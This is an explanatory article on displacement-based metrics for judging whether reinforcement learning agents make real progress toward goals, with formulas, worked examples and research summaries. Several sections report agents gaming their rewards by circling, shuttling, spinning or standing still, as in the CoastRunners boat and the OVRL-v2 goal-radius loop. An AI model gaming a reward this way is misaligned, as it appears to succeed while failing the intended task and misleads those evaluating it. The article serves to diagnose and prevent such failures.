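# Displacement-based metrics for goal-directed behaviour in reinforcement learning agents

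## Reward, movement and goals: the background

Displacement-based metrics measure how an agent's position changes while it performs a task. They include how far the agent ends from its starting point, how much of that movement is in the direction of a goal, and how widely its final positions vary over repeated attempts. Researchers apply them to robots and simulated agents that use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Researchers in that field usually evaluate an agent by the total reward it collects, but an agent can collect a lot of reward while staying close to its starting point.

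Roboticists, researchers in embodied navigation (how agents find their way through real or simulated spaces) and biologists who track animals and cells developed similar measures of displacement for their own purposes. They often use different names for the same quantity, and no standard test is called "displacement metrics".

### Agents, policies and returns

In reinforcement learning, the agent is whatever makes the decisions, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. For a delivery robot, the state might include its position and its camera image, and the actions might be rolling forward and turning. The designer might set the reward to 1 for reaching the right door and −1 for hitting a wall.

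The policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that the agent uses to choose its actions. Most policies give probabilities rather than fixed choices, so the same robot may turn left at a corner one time and right the next. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state until the agent finishes or runs out of time. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode.

Textbooks often define the return with a discount, so that later rewards count for less. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that most agents train on a discounted sum while researchers typically report the undiscounted reward per episode. Here "return" always means the undiscounted total.

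A high return shows that an agent is reaching its goal only if the rewards track whether it does, and designers often reward several things at once. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a driving simulator. The reward function subtracted 1 for a collision and added up to 0.4 per step for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. Over the first four million training steps, the agent learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85. It then learned to speed up. It crashed more often, but the extra reward for speed made up for the penalties, so the return alone would not have shown a problem.

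Rachum and colleagues recommend that researchers keep training agents on the return but define separate "behaviour measures", numbers that express how strongly a policy shows some pattern of interest. Rachum and colleagues compute these measures from the policy's action probabilities on a fixed set of observations, so they don't have to run the agent. Displacement metrics serve a similar purpose, but an evaluator has to run episodes to see how the agent moves, and chance affects every value.

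In navigation, a reward may not make an agent travel. *Sight Over Site* (2025) added a penalty for lingering in one spot, so that its inspection robot would move forward instead of rotating in place.

Counting successes instead of rewards still misses some differences in how agents move. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) compared seven policies for robot arms, partly on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Two of the policies, Cosmos Policy and VLA-JEPA, succeeded almost equally often, in 98.0 and 97.1 percent of episodes. The paper also measured directness, which is the net displacement of the object each robot had to move divided by the length of the object's path. Cosmos Policy averaged 0.744 and VLA-JEPA 0.407, so VLA-JEPA moved objects by much more roundabout routes despite its similar success rate.

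### Notation

Write $x_0$ for the agent's position at the start of an episode, $x_t$ for its position after $t$ steps, and $x_T$ for its last position, where $T$ is the number of steps it took. The goal is at $g$. The length of step $t$ is the straight-line distance $\lVert x_t - x_{t-1} \rVert$. The path length is the sum of all the step lengths:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_t - x_{t-1} \rVert$$

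The net displacement is the straight-line distance between the first and last positions:

$$D = \lVert x_T - x_0 \rVert$$

An agent that walks 3 units east and then 4 units north has a path length $L$ of 7 and a net displacement $D$ of 5. $D$ can never exceed $L$, and the two are equal only when the agent moves in a straight line without turning back. $D$ does not include direction, so the displacement vector $x_T - x_0$, which is (3, 4) for this agent, is needed when direction matters.

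Measured path length depends on the interval between recorded positions. Bailey and Claridge (2026), in *Effect of sampling on the descriptive distributions of correlated random walks*, study the effect of keeping only every second, fourth or eighth point of a persistent walk, a random walk that tends to keep its last heading. The wider the gaps, the more the walk resembles one with no persistence. The examples below therefore count every step.

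### Four example agents

Four simple agents serve as test cases for every measure in the following sections. Each starts at (0, 0) on an open plane, with the first coordinate running east and the second north, and takes steps of length 1. Reaching the goal at (40, 0) gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode; otherwise the episode ends after 100 steps. A checkpoint near the start, at (5, 5), gives a reward of 3 every time the agent passes it. A designer might add such a checkpoint to encourage the agent to set off.

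The arriver walks 40 steps east to the goal and stops. The circler walks five laps around a square with sides of 5 units. Each lap takes 20 steps, passes the checkpoint once and ends at the start. The random walker chooses the direction of each step uniformly at random. The straight runner goes 100 steps north.

| Agent | Steps | Return | Path length $L$ | Net displacement $D$ | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
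| Arriver | 40 | 10 | 40 | 40 | (40, 0) |
| Circler | 100 | 15 | 100 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Random walker | 100 | usually 0 | 100 | varies, typically about 10 | varies |
| Straight runner | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | (0, 100) |

The circler's return is 15 and the arriver's is 10, although the circler finishes where it started. If discounting reduces a reward's value by one percent for every step the agent takes before collecting it, the circler still leads by about 9.4 to 6.7. Castro describes another common adjustment, in which researchers who train agents on Atari games clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1 before the agent learns from it. The checkpoint and the goal would then each give a reward of 1, and the circler would lead by 5 to 1.

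An agent with a high return may or may not have reached the goal. One that made three laps and then walked to the goal would collect 19, more than either of the other two. Returns at the bottom of the table are just as uninformative. The straight runner and the random walker usually tie at zero, though one has travelled 100 units from the start and the other perhaps ten.

The recording problem applies here too. If an evaluator logged the circler's position only once every 20 steps, the agent would appear not to move, and its measured path length would be zero. If they logged it every 10 steps, the agent would appear to shuttle between the start and the checkpoint, with a measured path length of about 71.

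### Four claims about movement

An evaluator looking at these paths might claim that an agent moves, that it moves in a consistent direction, that it moves toward the goal, or that it moves because of the goal. People easily confuse these claims, but each requires different evidence.

The least demanding claim is that an agent moves, and path length is enough to establish it. The arriver has the shortest path of the four, so a long path does not indicate good navigation. Movement is still worth checking, because some other measures give high scores to an agent that does very little. Mai and colleagues found that a failed robot policy can score well on smoothness because the robot barely moves, so they counted failed episodes with very small changes in the robot's commands. These made up 9.3 percent of episodes for one policy, π0, and at most 1.3 percent for each of the other six.

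An agent moves in a consistent direction when its steps add up instead of cancelling. The straight runner and the arriver both do this perfectly. The circler does it for five steps at a time, along each side of its square, but not over a full lap. The claim that an agent moves in a consistent direction doesn't refer to a goal, so an evaluator could check it without knowing that there was one.

To say that the agent moves toward the goal, the evaluator has to include $g$ in the calculation. The straight runner then no longer qualifies, because it began 40 units from the goal and ended almost 108 units away. The random walker ends nearer to the goal than it began in somewhat fewer than half of its episodes, purely by luck, so progress in a single episode is weak evidence of goal-directed behaviour. Movement toward a goal also doesn't have to be consistent in direction. An agent that must walk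 around a building, for example, may spend half its path heading the wrong way.

The claim that the agent moves because of the goal is causal, and it is the hardest to support. Suppose an agent reaches the goal by following the policy "walk east for 40 steps, then stop", which ignores where the goal is. Its path would be identical to that of an agent that located the goal and headed for it, so any formula that uses only the positions $x_0$ to $x_T$ and the goal $g$ must give both agents the same score. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs to know what each would have done had the goal been somewhere else. An agent can also respond to the goal but make hardly any progress, as when a robot heads straight for it and gets stuck against a wall.

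### Where the measures come from

In data from one study of robot locomotion, some of the first three claims hold without the others. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Environment for Particle Robot Navigation and Object Manipulation*, Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2022) simulated particle robots, which are discs that can only expand and contract. A single disc cannot travel, but a cluster can crawl if its members expand and contract in a wave. The researchers compared a hand-written wave policy with three standard learning algorithms, giving each 2,500 steps. They measured total distance (the path length), net displacement, and projected displacement, the part of the displacement along the line from the start to the goal.

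The learned policies covered nearly the same total distance as the hand-written one, but in the simplest navigation task their net displacement was 6.6 to 10.8 percent of the hand-written policy's. Across the three algorithms and three navigation tasks, eight of the nine combinations moved the cluster less than one unit in the right direction. Shen and colleagues concluded that the algorithms were beginning to solve self-propulsion but struggled with navigation. These results come from small, early baselines and do not show how current methods perform. The reward already depended on movement toward the goal, so low returns were to be expected. The displacement figures are instructive because they also show that the policies had more trouble steering the cluster than moving it.

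Evaluators of embodied navigation often have a reference route to compare against. *EmbodiedWorld-200K* (2026), which presents a dataset for training embodied agents, uses both an endpoint error and a score for how closely the agent's path follows the reference. The endpoint error is the same for a direct walk and an erratic detour that finish at the same position. The path score distinguishes them, but it also penalises sensible alternative routes. The paper describes the endpoint error as a measure of "goal-directed" displacement. In the terms used above, it is evidence that the agent moved toward the goal, but it does not show why.

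According to *Modelling the movements of organisms by stochastic theory in a comoving frame*, Ross and Pearson introduced random walks as models of migrating organisms around 1905. In the simplest version, every step has the same length and a new random direction. Biologists later added the persistent walk, in which each heading resembles the last but there is no destination, and the biased walk, in which something draws the animal toward a place or in a fixed direction. Bailey and Claridge note that the persistent walk has become a popular null model, a model of movement without a goal against which to compare what an animal does.

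Persistence and attraction can both produce long, fairly straight tracks, so they are easy to confuse. *When to be discrete*, a 2014 paper on animal-movement models, distinguishes them by their source. In a persistent walk, the animal's previous heading keeps it on course for a short while, whereas an attraction keeps pulling the animal whichever way it was last facing. This closely matches the distinction between moving in a consistent direction and moving toward a goal.

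*A three component model for superdiffusive motion effectively describes migration* treats each movement of a cell as the sum of three vectors: a random vector, a persistence vector that points in the direction the cell last moved, and a bias vector that points the same way for every cell, for instance toward a chemical attractant. Suppose the persistence vector is (2, 0), the bias vector is (0, 1) and the random vector is (−0.5, 0.5). The cell then moves by (1.5, 1.5). Of the 1.5 units it moves toward the attractant, 1 comes from the bias and 0.5 from the random vector. Cell biologists have an advantage over someone who studies a single recorded path, because they can compare cells under a directional stimulus with cells that move freely.

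## How an agent can earn reward without making progress

The circler earned a higher return than the arriver because its route passed a reward that it could collect again on every lap. Designers can create a similar mismatch with a penalty that the agent avoids most easily by staying still, or with a bonus for moving toward the goal but no matching penalty for moving away. In each case, the return becomes a poor measure of progress, which is the distance to the goal at the start minus the distance at the end.

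### Rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly

Looping earns more reward than reaching the goal when the rewards on each lap exceed the penalties and the agent has time for enough laps. The circler earns 3 for every 20-step lap, so it would collect 9 in a 60-step episode, less than the arriver's 10, and 12 in an 80-step episode. With no time limit and a discount of one percent per step, endless circling has a discounted return of about 14.9, compared with about 6.7 for walking straight to the goal, so leaving the loop would lower the agent's return.

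OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game does not directly reward them for advancing. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

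### Penalties that favour staying still

In *Embodied Visual Navigation with Automatic Curriculum Learning in Real Environments*, Morad, Mecca and colleagues (2020) trained agents to find objects indoors without bumping into anything. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and −0.25 for a collision, which ended the episode. It also received 0.25 whenever it was some distance from all its earlier positions in the episode, plus 0.01 for each metre it moved. Without the bonus for new positions, the agent learned to spin in place to avoid the collision penalty and had difficulty unlearning this.

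Suppose an agent that moves around reaches the target with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes. Ignoring the tiny reward for distance, its average return is $p - 0.25(1 - p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.2. In tests by Morad and colleagues, a policy of random actions succeeded in 3 percent of episodes. If all its other episodes ended in a crash, its average return would be about −0.21, while an agent that spins gets exactly 0. The reward for distance hardly helps, because a forward step of 0.2 metres earns 0.002, so it takes 125 steps to offset one collision.

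A skilled navigator would earn about 1, so spinning is far from the best policy. But it is a local maximum, so small changes to the policy lower the return. An agent early in training that moves a little more also crashes a little more, and it loses reward before it navigates well enough to gain any. The bonus for new positions gets the agent out of this local maximum, but it rewards new positions whether or not they are nearer the target. A reward for every step without a fall, as in the simulated Ant robot's reward function, can also encourage standing still.

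### Bonuses for approaching the goal

If the only reward is at the goal, an untrained agent may never find it. Designers therefore often add an extra reward, called a shaping term, to guide learning. In navigation, the obvious choice is to reward the agent for getting closer to the goal.

Suppose the designer of the running example adds a reward of 1 for every unit by which the agent reduces its straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty when the distance grows. The agent that reaches the goal then earns 40 in bonuses and 10 at the goal, for a return of 50. An agent that moves back and forth between (0, 0) and (1, 0) earns 1 on every second step, so its return after 100 steps is also 50. With a longer time limit, it would earn more than the agent that reaches the goal.

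In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), an agent had to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a particular place. The case became a standard warning about shaping, because an agent that receives a bonus for progress toward the goal can ride in a loop and collect the bonus indefinitely.

One remedy is to limit when the agent can collect the bonus. Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, trained agents to make a series of deliveries using Street View images of New York, London and Paris. An agent completed a delivery when it came within 100 metres of the goal. It could also earn early rewards once it was within 200 metres:

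$$r_t = \max\left(0, \min\left(1, \frac{200 - d_t}{100}\right)\right) \times r^g$$

Here $d_t$ is the agent's distance from the goal in metres and $r^g$ is the reward for reaching it. At 150 metres, the early reward is half the goal reward. The images were about 10 metres apart, so an agent approaching in a straight line could collect roughly 4.5 times the goal reward on the way, and it could have earned a large reward by circling nearby. Mirowski and colleagues therefore gave each early reward only once per image location, and only while the agent was getting closer to the goal.

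This rule limits the total reward but doesn't penalize retreat, so an agent could still earn extra reward by backing away and approaching along a different street. To keep this from affecting their evaluation, the researchers reported only the rewards for reaching goals. They also kept the zone of early rewards small, because an agent might follow the rising rewards instead of learning to read the description of the goal. Such an agent would make real progress during training without knowing where the goal was.

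### Potential-based shaping

Another remedy is to take away as much reward when the agent moves away from the goal as it earns for moving the same distance closer. Write $d_t$ for the distance to the goal after $t$ steps. If the bonus for each step is $d_{t-1} - d_t$, whether positive or negative, the intermediate distances cancel, and the bonuses over an episode of $T$ steps add up to $d_0 - d_T$, which is the agent's progress. The shuttling agent gets 0, the agent that arrives gets 40 and the one that runs straight gets about −68.

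Potential-based shaping generalises this idea. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trace it to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for every state $s$ that is usually higher nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

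where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, 0.99 for a discount of one percent per step. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this addition leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They also proved that no other form of shaping can guarantee this unless the designer knows more about the environment and its rewards.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting, when $\gamma = 1$. Take a loop of $k$ steps that returns the agent to its starting state, so that $s_k = s_0$. Then

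$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_k) - \Phi(s_0) = 0$$

When the shaping rewards for a lap are added up, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. Only the first and last potentials remain, and they are equal because the agent ends where it started. Let $\Phi$ be minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and suppose the circling agent walks its square anticlockwise. It receives shaping rewards of 5.000, −0.355, −4.956 and 0.311 on the four sides, which add up to zero. A bonus that rewarded approach without penalising retreat would have given it 5.311 per lap.

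With discounting, each shaping reward counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before it. The same cancellation gives

$$F(s_0, s_1) + \gamma F(s_1, s_2) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} F(s_{T-1}, s_T) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

For a loop of $k$ steps this equals $(\gamma^k - 1)\Phi(s_0)$, which is no longer zero. The circler's 20-step lap earns about 7.3, but it only brings forward shaping reward that the agent would otherwise collect later. If the designer sets the potential to zero in terminal states, which end the episode, then every path to a terminal state earns exactly $-\Phi(s_0)$ in discounted shaping reward, or 40 in the example. An agent that makes a lap first therefore has only 32.7 left to collect afterwards.

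An agent that runs out of time is usually in a state with nonzero potential, and that potential still affects its total shaping reward. After 100 steps, the circler is back at a potential of −40, and its discounted shaping reward totals 25.4, which is 14.6 less than the arriver's. The gap is smaller in longer episodes because $\gamma^T$ is smaller. At 324 steps, the limit that Khabibullaev and Dandekar used, $\gamma^T$ is about 0.04.

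The guarantee also holds when the optimal policy is a bad one. If the running example had no time limit, shaping would add 40 to both the circler's and the arriver's discounted return, and the circler would keep its lead of about 8.2. Potential-based shaping avoids adding a new profitable loop, but it can't remove one that the other rewards already contain. In the boat race, whether shaping created the loop depends on which rewards count as the task. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as shaping rewards added to the intended goal of finishing quickly. Hitting the same targets on every lap gives a positive total around the loop, so those rewards can't be differences of a potential, and they changed the optimal policy from racing to circling.

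Researchers who watch undiscounted returns can be misled even when the shaping is correct. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the shaping reward into two parts:

$$F(s, s') = \big(\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big) + (\gamma - 1)\Phi(s')$$

The first part rewards progress and sums to zero when the agent returns to where it started. The second part adds a small amount on every step, which is positive whenever the potential is negative. An agent that stands still 40 units from the goal earns 0.4 per step from this second part, or 40 over 100 steps. These additions don't change which policy has the highest discounted return, but they can inflate the undiscounted return of an agent that makes no progress.

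### An agent that kept leaving the goal

A shaping term can appear to penalise an agent for moving away from the goal and still let it earn reward without making progress. *OVRL-v2* (Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent to find the place where a photograph was taken. The agent could move forward 0.25 metres, turn 30 degrees or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 1 metre of the goal. The initial reward function, taken from earlier work, gave 5 for stopping in the right place, 5 more for stopping while facing the goal, and a shaping reward for every reduction in geodesic distance (the length of the shortest passable route). It also subtracted 0.01 per step.

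The problem lay in one further term, which rewarded the agent for turning toward the goal once it was inside the 1-metre radius. With $\theta_t$ for the angle between the agent's heading and the goal, and $r_g$ for the radius, the term was

$$[d_t < r_g] \times (\theta_{t-1} - \theta_t)$$

The bracket equals 1 inside the radius and 0 outside it. Inside the radius, the agent lost as much reward by turning away from the goal as it gained by turning back, but outside it, turning away lost nothing. The agent learned to enter the radius, turn toward the goal, leave, turn round without losing reward and enter again. It never ended the episode. Each visit could bring a reward of at most about 3.14 (180 degrees in radians), so four full-value visits would have brought more than the 10 available for stopping correctly.

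The agent could return to the same state with a positive total from this term, so the term could not have come from a potential. Yadav and colleagues fixed this by defining a new angle that equals $\theta_t$ inside the radius and $\pi$ outside it, and rewarding reductions in that angle. An agent that enters at an angle of 150 degrees gains 0.52 for entering and 2.62 for turning to face the goal, then loses 3.14 when it leaves. The loop now earns nothing from this term, and the agent loses reward overall because of the penalty per step.

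With the old reward function, the agent began to exploit the angle term after about 300 million training steps. Its training reward rose sharply while its success rate in unfamiliar buildings fell. At its best, it succeeded in 76.5 percent of episodes, compared with 82.0 percent with the corrected function. The gap was wider on SPL, which gives less credit for a success when the agent takes a longer route than necessary. The agent scored 44.1 with the old function and 58.7 with the corrected one. These figures come from the point in training with the highest success rate, so they probably understate how badly the agent did once it had settled into the loop. Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier work missed the flaw because it appears only in larger experiments. In their own smaller agent, the correction improved SPL from 27.9 to 33.5 but left the success rate almost unchanged.

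### Shaping when the agent sees only its surroundings

The guarantee for potential-based shaping concerns the best possible policy, which an agent may not find. To test what happens during learning, Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on two tasks in a 9-by-9 grid. A wall crossed the grid in one task and a strip of lava in the other, each with a single opening. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no task reward. The agent had no memory and saw only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 square of cells around it. It earned between 0.1 and 1 for reaching the goal, with more for a faster route. Episodes lasted at most 324 steps.

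Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared potentials based on straight-line distance, potentials based on geodesic distance, the unshaped task reward, and a one-sided bonus that did not penalise retreat. They scaled both types of potential to equal −1 at the start. In one condition they also lowered the potential next to lava, which made no detectable difference. They trained each combination of reward, task and view ten times, for a total of 160 runs of three million steps each, and chose most of their comparisons in advance. The table gives the average success rate over training.

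| Reward during training | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Geodesic potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| One-sided bonus | 0.00 | not tested | 0.00 | not tested |

None of the 20 runs with the one-sided bonus learned either task. These runs used the same distances as the straight-line potential, so the failure came from how the bonus treated retreat. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured this behaviour with the loop rate, the share of episodes in which some state repeats when the agent always takes its most probable action. A state includes the agent's position and heading. Because these agents had no memory and the map stayed fixed during an episode, an agent that returned to an earlier state would repeat the same actions until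 time ran out. With the one-sided bonus, the loop rate was 1.0 in one task and 0.997 in the other.

However, a loop doesn't prove that the agent is exploiting a bonus. On the lava task with the larger view, agents with only the task reward ran out of time in 38 percent of episodes when they took their most probable actions. They looped in all of those episodes, though looping earned them nothing. They had failed to find the opening. The geodesic potential helped because it led agents through the opening, while the straight-line potential could lead them up to the lava. The advantage of the geodesic potential over no shaping was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007).

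Both potentials also made deaths more common early in training. Lava is a terminal state, so its potential is zero, and an agent that steps into it from a negative potential earns a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, that step earns about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step toward the goal earns about 0.12. Dying gives no advantage over a whole episode, since every path to a terminal state earns the same discounted shaping. But in the first 500,000 training steps with the larger view, 53 percent of episodes ended in lava under the straight-line potential, compared with 29 percent under the geodesic potential and 23 percent without shaping.

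The most puzzling failure occurred in the wall task with the smaller view, where three of the ten runs with the geodesic potential never learned, although all ten unshaped runs did. The failed agents looped in every test episode and ran out of time in almost every training episode. In these runs, episodes that timed out earned more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14).

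The small reward given at every step looked like the obvious cause. It is up to 0.01 per step at the starting distance, so it can total 3.24 over a full episode but only about 0.1 over a successful episode of 20 steps. The theorem compares discounted totals over whole episodes, but PPO learns from individual steps and short sequences of steps. The software in this study also rescaled the rewards.

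To test this explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential everywhere except in terminal states. Standing still then gave a small negative shaping reward at any point nearer the goal than the start, and zero at the starting distance. In the eight runs that learned, episodes that reached the goal now had a higher undiscounted shaping total (−0.10 to −0.16) than those that timed out (−0.61 to −0.85), reversing the order seen with the original potential. But two of the ten runs still never learned. The loop rate was 0.47, compared with 0.41 with the original potential, a difference well within chance. The average success rate over training was 0.61, no better than before.

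The payment on every step therefore can't explain the loops by itself, and their cause remains unknown. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two possibilities that they did not test. When the agent has a small view, the part of the algorithm that estimates future reward may be unable to learn the shaped values, or the rescaling of rewards may interfere. They chose the experiment with the shifted potential after seeing the first results. Ten runs are also too few to detect a modest improvement. They found no evidence that shaping helps more when the agent sees less.

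### What the positions would have shown

The spinning agent would be easy to identify from a log of positions, because its path length and net displacement would both be close to zero. Path length distinguishes it from the circling agent, which also ends where it began but walks 100 units. The bicycle rider would travel a long path but make little progress. In the street-navigation task, an agent that collected early rewards would have stayed between 100 and 200 metres from the goal while its path grew longer.

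The boat's circling is harder to detect because the boat first had to reach the lagoon, so its net displacement over the whole episode might be large. An evaluator would have to measure displacement over shorter stretches, each a little longer than one lap. Once the boat was in the lagoon, its displacement over any such stretch could not exceed the lagoon's width, however far it travelled.

Net displacement and progress would both have given the photograph-finding agent a nearly perfect score, because it crossed the building to within about a metre of the goal and stayed nearby. The loop is visible in the agent's path, which Yadav and colleagues plotted for one episode, and an evaluator could detect it automatically by counting how often the agent crosses the goal radius. Agents that died in the lava pose a similar problem, because one that dies halfway to the goal has still made substantial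 progress. The evaluator therefore also needs to know how each episode ended.

In the grid tasks, net displacement can't exceed about 8.5 cells for a path confined to the area between the start and the goal, even if the agent takes all 324 steps. The share of steps that return to an already visited state is more informative. On the lava task with the larger view, this share was 30 percent for agents trained with the straight-line potential and 9 percent for those trained with the geodesic potential. An evaluator with only the agent's positions would overcount these returns, because an agent that turns on the spot to look around changes state but stays in the same cell.

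The evaluator also can't tell from positions alone whether a loop earns reward, so they would need the reward at each step as well. In the runs that failed with the geodesic potential, positions and rewards together would have shown that agents earned more by looping than they would have at the goal. That would have suggested that the reward given on every step caused the loops, but reversing that reward did not stop them.

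## Distance from the start and straightness of the path

An evaluator who suspects that an agent is looping or standing still can measure how far it gets from its starting point. The calculation needs only the recorded positions, so it works even when a task has no goal location. Because it ignores direction, an agent can get the best score by running steadily away from its goal.

### Scores for the example agents

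Net displacement uses only the first and last positions in an episode. If an agent walks 50 units out and 50 units back, its net displacement is zero, so evaluators sometimes report the maximum displacement as well. This is the greatest distance from the start that the agent reaches at any time:

$$D_{\max} = \max_{0 \le t \le T} \lVert x_t - x_0 \rVert$$

The straightness index is the net displacement divided by the path length, $D/L$. It is 1 for a straight line and 0 for a path that ends where it began. Some software records the distance from the coordinate origin instead of the net displacement. The two are equal only if the episode starts at the origin, as it does for the example agents.

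| Agent | Net displacement $D$ | Maximum displacement | Path length $L$ | Straightness $D/L$ | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arriver | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1 | yes |
| Circler | 0 | 7.1 | 100 | 0 | no |
| Random walker | 10 (root mean square) | about 11 on average | 100 | about 0.1 | almost never |
| Straight runner | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 | no |

The random walker's root-mean-square displacement is the square root of its average squared net displacement over many episodes. For steps of length 1 in independent random directions, this equals the square root of the number of steps, or 10 for 100 steps. Codling, Plank and Benhamou (2008), in *Random walk models in biology*, give an approximation that puts the ordinary average displacement slightly lower, at about 8.9 for 100 steps.

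The straight runner has the largest net displacement and ties with the arriver on straightness, but it finishes far from the goal. The arriver could not have scored higher on displacement without passing the goal. When the goal is 40 units away, a good agent's net displacement should be close to 40, not as large as possible. An agent with a displacement of exactly 40 may still have missed the goal by going in the wrong direction.

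The circler and the random walker both have low straightness, though their paths look very different. *Emergent Intelligence* (2026), which studies the movement of artificial agents, pairs straightness with a score for how well a circle fits the path. A closed loop has a straightness near 0, and a circular one also has a circle-fit score near 1.

### The Ant robot

Gymnasium, a widely used library of reinforcement learning tasks, includes a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. According to the Farama Foundation's *Ant* documentation, the robot's task is to move forward, in the positive $x$ direction, with no particular destination. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds each, and by default it ends early if the torso gets too low or too high.

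Write $X_t$ for the robot's x-coordinate after $t$ steps, $a_t$ for the list of eight torques that it applies to its joints, and $F_t$ for the contact forces on its body. With the default weights, the reward for a step on which the robot stays healthy, meaning that its torso is at an acceptable height, is

$$r_t = 1 + \frac{X_t - X_{t-1}}{0.05} - 0.5\,\lVert a_t \rVert^2 - 0.0005\,\lVert F_t \rVert^2$$

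Dividing by 0.05 is the same as multiplying by 20, so the forward rewards for an episode add up to $20(X_T - X_0)$ once the intermediate positions cancel. The table shows the total reward the robot would receive over 1,000 healthy steps, excluding the penalties for torque and contact.

| Behaviour | Return before costs | Final distance from the origin |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 1,000 | about 0 m |
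| Runs 50 m forward along $x$ | 2,000 | about 50 m |
| Runs 50 m sideways along $y$ | 1,000 | about 50 m |
| Runs 50 m backward along $x$ | 0 | about 50 m |
| Runs 25 m forward and comes back | 1,000 | about 0 m |

A robot that runs sideways receives the same return as one that stands still, and distance from the origin does not distinguish between the three robots that finish 50 metres away. An evaluator with both measurements could identify the sideways runner, because a robot that had run 50 metres forward would have received twice the return.

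The cost terms make the return harder to interpret. A torque of 0.5 on every joint reduces the reward by 1 per step, which cancels the reward for staying healthy. A robot that ran 50 metres forward with torques of this size would earn about 1,000, no more than one that stood still and applied almost no torque. The contact cost matters much less because the software limits each of the 78 force components to between −1 and 1, which keeps the total to at most 39 per episode.

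*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) reports that a reward for not falling led to policies that stood still for 1,000 steps on several simulated robots, including an early version of Ant. Such a reward can discourage the risky attempts from which a robot learns to walk. The paper's training method makes small random changes to a policy and keeps moving it in the directions that earn more reward.

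Their humanoid robot received a reward of 5 for every step without a fall, so it could earn nearly 5,000 by standing still. Other researchers had used returns of 2,500 and 5,280 as thresholds for success on this task. A stationary robot would easily pass the lower threshold and come within about 6 percent of the higher one. The random search researchers considered these thresholds meaningless for locomotion and used 6,000 instead. During training, they also removed the reward for not falling, but they kept it when they evaluated the finished policies. A net displacement close to zero would have identified the stationary robots whatever the return threshold.

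Removing this reward doesn't always help. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated walking robot with a different algorithm and compared rewards of 0, 1 and 5 for each step without a fall. The robot did best with 1. It tended to fall forward with no such reward and stood still when the reward was too large.

The Ant experiments in *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) used a simpler reward. The researchers set the healthy reward and both costs to zero, so the reward depended only on changes in the x-coordinate. The undiscounted return is therefore proportional to the robot's displacement along $x$.

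Ant's log records the robot's x- and y-coordinates and its distance from the origin. By default, the policy doesn't receive the coordinates, so an evaluator has to read them from the log. At the start of each episode, the software randomly shifts each coordinate by up to 0.1 metres, so the distance from the origin can differ from the net displacement by up to about 0.14 metres. This difference matters only for a robot that barely moves.

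Before version 5 of the task, the logged positions and distance lagged one simulation step behind the robot's actual position. The lag was 0.01 seconds, a fifth of the duration of one action, so at 1 metre per second the error was about a centimetre. The Farama Foundation fixed this in version 5 and made other changes that affect the return. Earlier versions could give the healthy reward on steps when the robot was unhealthy, and version 4 left out the contact cost by default. An evaluator who compares returns across studies therefore needs to know which version each study used.

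### Distance and displacement in the particle-robot study

In the particle-robot study, Shen and colleagues trained policies with the learning algorithms DQN, A2C and PPO for 10 million steps each, then compared them with the hand-written wave policy. A central controller sent commands to all the discs at once.

In the simplest task, crawling to a goal across open ground, the four methods' path lengths were too similar to rank them, but the wave policy had by far the largest net displacement. DQN's net displacement was 10.8 percent of the wave policy's, A2C's was 9.1 percent and PPO's was 6.6 percent. The learned policies' straightness was therefore also about a tenth of the wave policy's or less. Projected displacement showed that most of this small movement was in the wrong direction.

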